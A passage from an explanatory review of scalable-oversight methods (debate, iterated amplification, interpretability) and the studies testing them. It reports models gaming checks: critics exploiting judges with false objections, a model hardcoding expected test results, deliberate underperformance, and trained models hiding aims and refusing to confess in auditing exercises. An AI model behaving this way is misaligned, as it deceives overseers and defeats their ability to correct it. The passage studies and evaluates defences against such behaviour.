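| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

The human result is promising, especially as consultancy left people's accuracy almost unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. But people in the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If the debate had only made them abandon their beliefs and pick at random, their accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 of the 16 points. The rest took them to 57.6%, which is far from reliable. People's confidence helped somewhat in identifying which verdicts to trust. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments,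 75% of people who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right, compared with 61% of everyone, but only about a quarter were that confident.

Debate can make a judge less accurate if the judge is too weak. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest judges, was right 72.3% of the time by itself, but debate reduced its accuracy to about the level of guessing. The weak judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues only failed to benefit from debate.

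Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the capability gap between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters to learn much from them, while the smallest models may be too weak to assess the arguments. People don't fit this explanation easily, because the gap between them and the debaters is presumably the largest. The researchers call the idea tentative because they didn't vary the gap while keeping everything else the same. Prior knowledge may better explain part of the pattern, since most of the larger models already knew the facts and had little room to improve, whereas people could learn something new from the debate.

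Human judges have weaknesses of their own, as Liu and colleagues found when they gave 369 people debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tricks: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim that anchors later judgments. They applied each trick sometimes to the side accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the side accusing an innocent suspect. Overall, the tricks shifted judgments by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was individually statistically significant.

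The result shows that an opponent's reply doesn't fully cancel the trick's effect. But the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six model judges and hadn't backfired with any of them, so we can't infer how often a debater would find such a trick through training. The danger for debate is that one side may be better at these methods than the other, even if both are equally good at the underlying task.

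Only 30% of people correctly identified which side was biased. Of those, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of everyone else. People who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This suggests that directing judges toward evidence they can check might help, but that remains untested, and people who focus on evidence may simply be better judges.

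Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and each used a single speaking order, so the stories where the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

### Letting the models settle their disagreement

If a weak judge can't tell which debater is right, the debaters could try to resolve the disagreement themselves. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method in which two models look for the crux of their disagreement, the premise or step on which it depends. After reading each other's arguments, each model either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They have up to five turns to agree, and then a weaker judge gives the final answer.

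The researchers chose 620 instances of difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. Disagreement resolution led judges to the correct answer 62.1% of the time on average, compared with 49.2% for ordinary debate, in which each model had to keep defending its first answer. Without help, the judges were correct 19.6% of the time.

With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two experts, the method beat debate by 6.3 percentage points for the weakest group of judges, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse than debate for the two stronger groups. A stronger judge may be able to learn from a dispute that only confuses a weaker one. This pattern comes from just one pair of experts.

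The method works with weak judges largely because they have so little to do. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer at least 99.5% of the time. The result depends much less on the gap between judge and experts, which looks like robustness to relative scale. But it does depend on the experts being honest and reasonably well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Jiang and colleagues assume honesty and warn that the experts may agree on a wrong answer. If they do, the judge offers almost no protection.

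In their figures, the better expert in each pair was right on these questions 64.6% of the time before any discussion, slightly more often than the judge was after disagreement resolution. Anyone who knew which expert was better could have done at least as well by trusting it from the start. Disagreement resolution is more useful when nobody knows which expert is better, but it didn't make the judge more accurate than the better expert.

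### Why the studies disagree

Some of the conflict comes from what each study compared debate with. Judges who hear only one side tend to agree with it, so consultancy is easy to beat. On the math problems in *When does debate help a weak judge*, the gpt-oss judge had a macro-F1 of 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but it scored 0.750 when it saw only the proposer's answer, with no arguments. Debate therefore beat consultancy there mainly by avoiding the harm that one-sided persuasion did. Jiang and colleagues used a tougher comparison, double consultancy, in which the judge reads arguments from both experts but neither expert replies to the other. Double consultancy scored 57.0%, well above debate.

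The tasks also differ in how easily a weak judge can check a claim. A judge can check a proposed rule for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle against the example grids, but it may lack the knowledge to check a claim about graduate-level chemistry. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles by itself but benefited greatly from a critic. The judges in the study by Jiang and colleagues solved 11–26% of their questions by themselves, and after a debate they often did no better than if they had picked one of the two experts' answers at random. If this difference explains the results, the gap that matters is in the ability to check claims, and a judge's own score on the task is a poor measure of it.

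The studies also differ in whether the models had to disagree. Carro and colleagues assigned one debater a false statement, and Jiang and colleagues didn't let their debaters change sides. In both studies, the judge always heard a capable model argue for something false. Elasky and colleagues let their critic agree with a correct answer, and when it did, the judge heard two capable models support the same answer. That makes the judge's task easier, but it is less like the contest that debate's theoretical guarantees describe.

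The results on rebuttals also differed. Elasky and colleagues found that dropping them made no measurable difference, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that one rebuttal helped a weakened judge. This may be because of whether the critic was trained. The untrained critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented objections, so a rebuttal had little to correct. The trained critic bluffed constantly, so Alice could use a rebuttal to expose its false objections.

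Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) takes an approach between the two. It uses best-of-n selection from up to 50 solutions, and up to 50 critiques of each, to imitate the effect of training either player. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. A rebuttal helped further on programming and on puzzles from an earlier version of ARC-AGI, but lowered accuracy on formal mathematical proofs.

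In the same experiments, choosing the most effective critiques brought no measurable benefit over an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary work that a fixed critic was no better than no critic, and concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. The amount of optimization could explain the difference. Best-of-n selection only chooses among answers the model would already produce, while long training gives a policy time to find what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that a stronger critic might become useful once the proposer is optimized harder. Its main experiments also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

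Even two training experiments can seem to disagree if they measure different things. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment in which the policy's accuracy improved even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. That experiment used easier problems, and because its policy could already solve most of them, its reasoning was restricted to leave room for improvement. A policy can apparently keep learning for a while from a judge that is becoming less accurate, so developers need to track the accuracy of both the policy and the judge.

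None of these studies trained debaters against human judges. The people in Carro and colleagues' study faced a model that nobody had trained to persuade them, and the policy that Kenton and colleagues trained faced only another model. Alice found a weakness in her judge within the first third of training when there was no critic, and Bob found one when there was no word limit. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that people also have weaknesses a trained debater could find.

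## Amplification under the three tests

In a debate, a model that helps the judge can also gain by fooling the judge. Iterated amplification uses helpers that have nobody to beat. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed it for tasks that are too large for a person to do or to judge, such as designing a city's transit system. It repeats a cycle:

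1. An overseer, usually a person, splits a question into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
3. The overseer combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly, without any splitting. This step is distillation.
5. The cycle starts again with the improved model, which can now answer larger parts.

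To compare two transit designs, the overseer might ask which one serves more people, which one costs less and what could go wrong with each. The cost question splits into construction and maintenance. At first the model's answers are useless, so the overseer can answer only the easiest questions. The model learns to answer those, which lets the overseer handle slightly harder ones. If every question splits into ten, after three cycles the model approximates the result of working through a tree with 1,000 small questions at the bottom.

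The overseer and the copies together form the amplified overseer. They have no outside measure of whether an answer is good, so the standard comes entirely from how the overseer splits questions and combines answers. The copies help produce the answers that the model imitates, whereas the helpers in recursive reward modeling help a person judge outputs.

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the two assumptions behind the method. A person must be able to split up a task that they can't do as a whole, and to do the smallest pieces themselves. For example, someone could split the job of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The interactions are easy to forget, and an answer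 that left them out would still look complete.

### What the 2018 experiments showed

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems. In one, the model received a rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and it had to compute where an item would be after up to 63 repetitions. The overseer, a short program the researchers wrote, could for example split 40 repetitions into 20 followed by another 20. A second model learned to imitate these splits so that the program didn't have to run every time.

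Models trained by amplification learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers, and almost as quickly as models trained on those answers. Amplification took somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Depending on the task, the program had to supply between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split it, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. Teaching a model how to split a task can therefore take far fewer examples than teaching it the task directly.

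The experiments show that the cycle can be stable without an outside measure of success. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show that people can split interesting real tasks, because every task had a known way to split it and no person took part.

The program also returned a question mark instead of a guess when the answers to the smaller questions were inconsistent. In a shortest-path task, for example, it checked that the proposed next point was adjacent to the current one. A check like this turns some wrong answers into missing answers, which is a graceful failure. But it needs a fact that the overseer can look up, and many real questions have no such fact.

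### Scaling down: how errors compound

If each of ten calls to the model has an independent 1% chance of failing, and any failure spoils the result, the combined answer fails 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of the time. Distillation may then teach the new model to fail just as often. If so, a second cycle of ten calls raises the failure rate to 63%, and a third raises it to almost 100%.

Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect. The amplified overseer was slightly less accurate on questions at each level than the model was on the level below, because it needed several correct answers from that level. The errors didn't build up much, since accuracy on the easiest questions quickly approached 100%.

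A wrong answer usually just makes the system less useful. Christiano was more concerned about calls in which the model stops trying to do what its overseers want. He expected one such call to make the whole answer untrustworthy. If so, a few cycles could turn a slightly unreliable model into a thoroughly unsafe system.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification. The system calls three copies of the model instead of one. They discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each then votes for every proposal it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

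If each copy independently fails with probability ε, at least two of the three fail with probability about 3ε². When ε is 1%, this is 0.03%. In the best case, the two sound copies always outvote a single bad one, so a combination of ten votes fails only 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.6% without voting. After another cycle of voting and combining, the rate is below 0.03%.

However, the remedy has its own problem with scaling down. If the model starts with a failure rate of 5%, the same procedure raises it to 7% after one cycle and 13% after two. The procedure lowers the failure rate only if it starts below about 3.5%, where voting removes errors faster than combining calls adds them.

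Even these figures are optimistic, because Christiano expected sound copies to be imperfect at recognizing one another's good proposals. In his example, there are 99 good answers and 1 bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies with good answers can't agree on one of them, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1%. A series of decisions is harder, since each copy may be following a different plan, and the winner of the first vote may be the only one that knows how to continue. The copies therefore need to agree on a plan that any of them could carry out.

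Reliability amplification also depends on relative scale. If two of the voters are friendly humans and the third is a malicious superintelligence, the third will probably dominate the discussion. Copies that spend time arguing also have less time to think about the task, so gaining reliability reduces capability somewhat. Christiano thought it quite plausible, though not certain, that combining the two kinds of amplification would still improve both reliability and capability.

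A reader raised a more basic objection, that a model may fail most of the time on some questions, and voting makes matters worse there. Christiano replied that his proposal assumed a different kind of failure, in which a copy is either sound on every input or not sound at all. He treated a model that is sound on most inputs but fails on a few as a separate problem, security amplification. The two problems are harder to separate in practice, because copies of one model have the same weights and so tend to have the same weak spots.

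Newer theory has a similar limit. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) works out what share of a task's linked claims a network of agents can settle when some agents or checkers give no answer. Its results suit a system like the 2018 program with its question marks. The paper assumes that every answer an agent gives is correct, and leaves confident mistakes and correlated failures to future work.

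### A million steps without an error

Voting can work extremely well when its assumptions hold. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built a system called MAKER and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, the best reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out the whole solution.

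MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model, and made a fresh call for every vote on every move. Each call received only the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept collecting votes on a move until one answer led every other by k votes.

Suppose that there are two candidate answers and each vote is right with probability p. The vote then picks the wrong answer with probability

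1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^k)

When p is 0.99, a lead of one vote gives an error rate of 1%, a lead of two gives about 1 in 10,000 and a lead of three about 1 in a million. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is therefore very sensitive to k:

| Chance that a single vote is wrong | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | Nearly 0% | 34% | 99% |
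| 1 in 10 | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% | Nearly 0% |

Setting k = 9 would bring even the last row to 99.7%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which makes long tasks not much harder than short ones. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on roughly 1 move in 1,000, and MAKER completed the puzzle without an error using k = 3.

The steps have to be small for this to work. With an error rate of 1% per move, only about one in 23,000 attempts at 1,000 moves is entirely correct, so a system that voted on blocks of 1,000 moves would typically need tens of thousands of attempts to find even one correct block.

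Some errors were correlated even in this uniform task. The first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent, and one move, for no apparent reason, took 18 votes to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text), because rambling answers often reflect confused reasoning. They warn that a single step with an unusually high error rate can make a long task fail.

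### When one step is hard

By the formula, if p is 0.4 on a single move, a vote with k = 3 gets that move wrong 77% of the time, so the whole puzzle is solved at most 23% of the time, however easy the other million moves are. Increasing k to 10 raises the error rate on that move to 98%.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes far fewer moves than the large Hanoi puzzle, 195 with 13 pieces on each side. They again supplied the strategy and asked for one move at a time, requiring a lead of three votes to accept a move. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. It was nearly perfect on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, where extra votes only confirmed the mistake.

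These hard moves are not always more common in larger puzzles. With the same voting method, GPT-5.2 solved 96% of puzzles with 16 pieces a side but none with 15. Developers who had tested only the larger puzzle would have had no warning that the method fails on the smaller one. Average accuracy is therefore a poor test of robustness to scaling down, because the outcome depends on the worst step.

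Pushkin and Abbé's solution was to split less finely. When the votes on a move disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead, from the current position and from the one before it. A wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which can reveal the mistake. With this change, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces a side, and GPT-5.2 solved all of those with 15. However, the system looks ahead only if the votes disagree, so it doesn't catch unanimous mistakes. Different models also struggled with largely different moves, which suggests mixing models could help.

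Both puzzles are easy cases for amplification. Each move has one correct answer, the current position contains all the information needed to find it, and people wrote the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish execution (carrying out a plan) from insight (finding one), and they tested only execution in the Hanoi puzzle. In a smaller experiment, they let models propose and vote on their own ways of splitting multiplication problems. The system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of pairs of six-digit numbers. This is a step toward real amplification, but arithmetic also has exact rules for splitting a problem and combining the results.

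### Splitting open-ended work

In most work, finding a good way to split up the task is part of the problem. *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured how much this part matters by varying one role at a time. One model split a factual question into searches, smaller agents ran the searches, and a fixed third model wrote the answer. A stronger splitter raised the share of exactly correct answers by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 for stronger searchers.

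This is a difficulty for amplification, which improves the workers in every cycle but leaves the splitting to a person whose abilities stay fixed. People may be better at splitting than the weaker models in that study. Christiano and colleagues also expected that a sophisticated model could eventually take over some of the splitting, but then errors in the splits could compound too.

Voting among workers doesn't catch a bad split of the task, because every worker may do its part correctly. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that reviews a company's software subscriptions. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes them easy to compare, but hides that one annual contract renews next week. Canceling a cheap, rarely used tool closes the budget gap, but breaks another tool that depends on it. These examples show how such failures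 happen but don't measure how common they are.

The benefit of splitting also varies greatly between tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team, giving both the same total computing budget:

| Task | Score of a single agent | Scores of the teams |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.4–63.1% for the three kinds of team whose members communicated |
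| Software engineering | 52.2% | 44.4–51.1% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | 17.0–34.6% |

In financial analysis, separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. In the crafting game, each step depended on the one before, and the teams invented unnecessary work. One team had one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly.

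The poor planning scores are weaker evidence against amplification than they seem. The teams' messages used up part of a fixed budget, whereas amplification can use many more calls than the model alone. Christiano and colleagues' scheme only needs the amplified overseer to be slightly better than the model, even if it is very inefficient, because distillation then turns the improvement into a better model. Kim and colleagues didn't test whether the teams would have outperformed the single agent with a larger budget.

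None of these studies ran the full cycle of splitting, distilling and splitting again on open-ended work. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as open questions which tasks can be usefully split and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when splitting them.

### Scaling up: a search inside the tree

A more capable system brings a different danger. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that an overseer with many copies of a model has a lot of computing power and could easily use it for a brute-force search. The search would select whatever exploits the errors in its evaluation. The overseer therefore has to know both how to split a question and how to avoid splits that add up to something dangerous.

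Suppose the overseer wants a good transit design. It asks ten copies for designs, each copy passes the request on to ten more, and so on, while other copies score the results. Each call is harmless, but together they amount to the scheme with a suggester and a verifier. If 1 design in 100,000 is bad but scores higher than every good one, a tree with three levels of requests produces 1,000 designs and picks a bad one 1% of the time. A tree with six levels produces a million and almost certainly picks a bad one. The model and the scoring are the same in both trees, so a test on the smaller tree would have given false reassurance.

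The overseer could avoid large searches and ask only for reasoning that it can follow. Demski and Garrabrant doubted that this would always be enough. They argued that people eventually split a problem as far as they know how and must then rely on some trial and error. A ban on search would make amplification safer but might leave it unable to solve the hardest problems, which are the reason for using it.

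Distillation makes this harder to check. The finished model no longer contains the tree, and Christiano and colleagues note that it may solve the task in a completely different way. They think this flexibility is important because splitting a problem is often much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But it means that even a careful review of the splits does not check the model people will use.

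How the model learns from the amplified overseer also matters. In the 2018 experiments it learned to reproduce the overseer's answers, so training did not favor answers that merely score well. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead use the amplified overseer to define a reward and train the model to maximize it, which would bring back the risk of reward hacking.

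### Relative scale: staying ahead of the model

Amplification addresses the capability gap unusually directly. The overseer contains copies of the model it oversees, so it improves when the model does. In the 2018 experiments, the model was always less accurate than the amplified overseer because it was learning to imitate that overseer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version that uses this lead for safety. The amplified overseer answers questions for the model to imitate and also inspects the model whenever the training target changes. As with chains of successive overseers, each overseer only has to oversee a model slightly weaker than itself.

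The overseer stays ahead of the model only while splitting up tasks helps. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45% of a task by itself. If this also holds with larger budgets, the overseer's lead will shrink as the model improves. Training by pure imitation would then stall, which is a graceful failure. It would be dangerous if developers responded by training the model further in some other way, such as on an outside reward, while still relying on an overseer that is no longer ahead.

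An overseer that answers questions better than the model may still not notice when one of the model's answers has a hidden purpose. Garrabrant's point about asymmetric games applies here because these are different tasks. For example, an overseer that is 10% better at designing transit systems might miss a flaw that the model deliberately put in its design.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

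In 2018, Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of Christiano's approach, and Christiano answered it point by point. Yudkowsky's central objection was that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He imagined good people operating the parts of a huge computer by hand without understanding what it computes. Their good intentions can't affect the result, because they can't tell whether the computer is doing good or harm.

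Christiano agreed that aligned parts are not enough, because a group of aligned agents could still carry out an unaligned search. He argued that misalignment comes from specific kinds of optimization. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't optimize in dangerous ways, combine them without introducing such optimization, and repeat. He accepted that amplification works only if people can increase capability without an unaligned search.

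This objection still stands, and MAKER is a concrete example. Meyerson and colleagues think workers that handle only one small step are safer because they are easier to contain and audit and have less opportunity to collude. But a worker that sees only one move of a puzzle can't tell what the puzzle is for. That is acceptable in the Towers of Hanoi, where people chose the goal and understand the strategy. If models also choose how to split the task, no person or model may understand the whole of it.

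Yudkowsky also doubted that many limited agents could match one deep thinker. He asked how agents that each work for a day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent an advanced method for training neural networks. He thought that unless some agent understood the mathematics, they would just be following the steps of a larger intelligence that none of them understood. Christiano replied that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers, and proposed testing this with experiments on simpler tasks. The experiments so far mostly concern execution, so they don't settle the disagreement. Cai and colleagues' finding that the splitter matters most gives Yudkowsky some support.

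A third objection concerned imitation. Yudkowsky accepted that a perfect imitation of a good person would be safe, and this attracted him to the approach. But he thought that a model able to imitate people so exactly would already be a superintelligence, which developers would need to have aligned by some other means. A less exact imitation might not be safe. For example, it is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but the tests don't show that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out radio signals.

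One part of this objection is weaker now, because small language models can already do the work of the individual agents, so developers don't need a superintelligence to get started. The other part remains, because a model that gives the same answers as a person in ordinary tests may still differ from that person in ways nobody has tested. Christiano had never planned to rely on perfect imitation and agreed that it was implausible.

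Yudkowsky and Christiano nearly agreed about the computational overhead. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version of the scheme to require about a million predictors, which would check one another for dishonesty. Christiano said that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and that even a tenfold one was almost certainly too much. By then he was pessimistic about large groups of predictors and had more hope for verification and transparency. MAKER shows that about three votes per move can be enough to correct random mistakes, but these are much easier to catch than deliberate deception.

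To detect hidden purposes, Christiano wanted what he called informed oversight, in which the overseer is smarter than the model and can see how the model reached its answer, perhaps because the two share some weights. He also wanted ways to find the rare situations in which a model would behave badly, including by understanding its internal workings. He considered both problems hard and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible. Amplification can supply a more capable overseer, but that overseer still needs a way to look inside the model.

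## Interpretability under the three tests

Developers who use reward modeling, debate or amplification judge a model mainly by what it writes. Those who rely on interpretability instead search the model's internal computation for harmful aims, or for signs that it is asserting something it represents as false. They can do this once, before releasing the model, or continuously while it runs.

At each layer, a language model turns each token of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Activations hold much of the information the model has computed so far, such as the user's likely language, but nobody can read that information directly from the numbers.

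### How the tools work

A probe is a small classifier that tests an activation for one property. To build a probe for false statements, developers run the model on sentences they know to be true or false and record each activation x. They then find weights w and a constant b that make w · x + b high for the false sentences and low for the true ones. Applying the probe takes little enough compute to do on every token, but developers have to choose the property in advance and supply labeled examples.

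A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained some for a small model in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The dictionaries had about 16,000 or 65,000 features, and the target was to use only 80 or 160 of them at a time. Training minimizes

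‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Here x̂ is the reconstructed activation, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the number of active features small. A person or another model then examines the texts that activate a feature to work out what the feature represents.

Activation oracles skip this step because they answer questions in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) copied the model under study, inserted activations into the copy's prompt, and trained the copy on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a movie review was positive. They then tested the oracle on models that hint at a secret word but never say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool.

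An oracle still depends on someone asking the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that doesn't need a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the model being studied. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

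For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the NLA's description mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end that line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a rhyme that fitted the edit, such as "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced the output.

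### Scaling down: does alignment reduce to interpretability?

Some researchers have argued that interpretability alone would be enough for alignment. If people could see everything a model computes, they could catch every problem before it did harm, and perhaps build an automatic supervisor to watch for problems constantly. Shimi accepted this for the sake of argument, and assumed that the tools could search efficiently for problems, but objected that the argument works only if interpretability is complete or almost complete. If the tools are merely good, they may miss the part of the model that contains a harmful aim.

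Shimi accepted that partial interpretability tools still provide evidence. He imagined tools that could show whether a model would deceive people, if researchers also had a precise account of deception. But producing that account is conceptual work, and the claim that interpretability is enough would discourage researchers from doing it.

Partial tools have already proved useful. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers left in the original language, and they found such pairs when they searched the data. The NLA's descriptions also contained invented details, but these did little harm because the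 researchers could check the hypothesis independently.

Used in this way, interpretability degrades gracefully when scaled down, since a weaker tool just finds fewer problems. It does harm if developers treat finding no problems as proof of safety and release a model they would otherwise have held back. The danger depends on how often the tools miss problems, which auditing exercises can measure.

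### What auditing exercises have found

In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a hidden aim and ask investigators to find it. In an influential 2025 exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four human teams discovered the aim. In another 2025 exercise, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' outputs couldn't identify which models were deliberately underperforming on tests.

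Human teams can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as encouraging users to become emotionally attached or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

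With conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective addition didn't look inside the model at all. An auxiliary model wrote many varied passages for the subject to continue, which raised success to 58.0%. The effect of the interpretability tools depended on how the subject had learned its behavior:

| Source of the hidden behavior | Training against confession | Average change in success from interpretability tools |
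|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behavior | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents describing the behavior | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Interpretability helped only with the easiest kind of model. Extra information can make an investigator less successful if much of it is misleading. For example, one tool adjusted the subject model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often admitted to faults it didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

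Sometimes the investigator failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a better case, a sparse autoencoder raised the number of runs that detected a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 to 8 of 16, but with two of the tools that only sampled text, the number was 15 of 16.

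NLAs did much better in a rerun of the 2025 exercise with an AI investigator, though the investigator still usually missed the underlying motive. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an investigator with an NLA but no access to the training data found the motive 12–15% of the time. Investigators without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Success also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward-model bias, whereas NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

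At these rates, a clean audit can be weak evidence that a model has no hidden aim. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has one. If an audit would find it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to 4.5%. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance only to 8%. Even 8% is optimistic, because the AuditBench investigator had ten guesses and a grader who knew the answer, while real developers would have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

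Planted aims may also be easier to find than aims that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behavior changes a small part of its activations in a recognizable way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates interpretability tools by how much they help an AI predict a model's behavior, and says it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviors carry over to natural ones.

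### What laboratories now expect

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from seeking complete understanding of models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into understandable parts. That team now gives more weight to work that could help within 18 months, such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior.

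These plans fit Shimi's argument well, since neither requires understanding almost everything. But Lindsey's main reasons for the change are that safety teams need interpretability now and that reading models' outputs may become less informative. The change is therefore weak evidence that full understanding is impossible.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, is more optimistic about full understanding. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers can study a model's own neurons without first translating its activations into a separate dictionary. A neuron is one of the basic units whose outputs make up a layer's computation, and Cammarata treats its positive and negative activity as separate "poles". He estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.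 He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, and found that image models remained understandable across a 300-fold range of sizes.

If Cammarata is right, larger models are not much harder to read neuron by neuron. He calls this a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. Even if the figures are accurate, a model with a million neurons would have 40,000–80,000 unexplained poles. Someone could also know what each neuron responds to without knowing what the neurons do together, and a harmful aim might depend on many neurons that look harmless individually.

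### Scaling up: how much the tools miss

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by the share of variance it explains. A score of 0% means its reconstructions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 100% means they are perfect. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated explained 60–80% of the variance.

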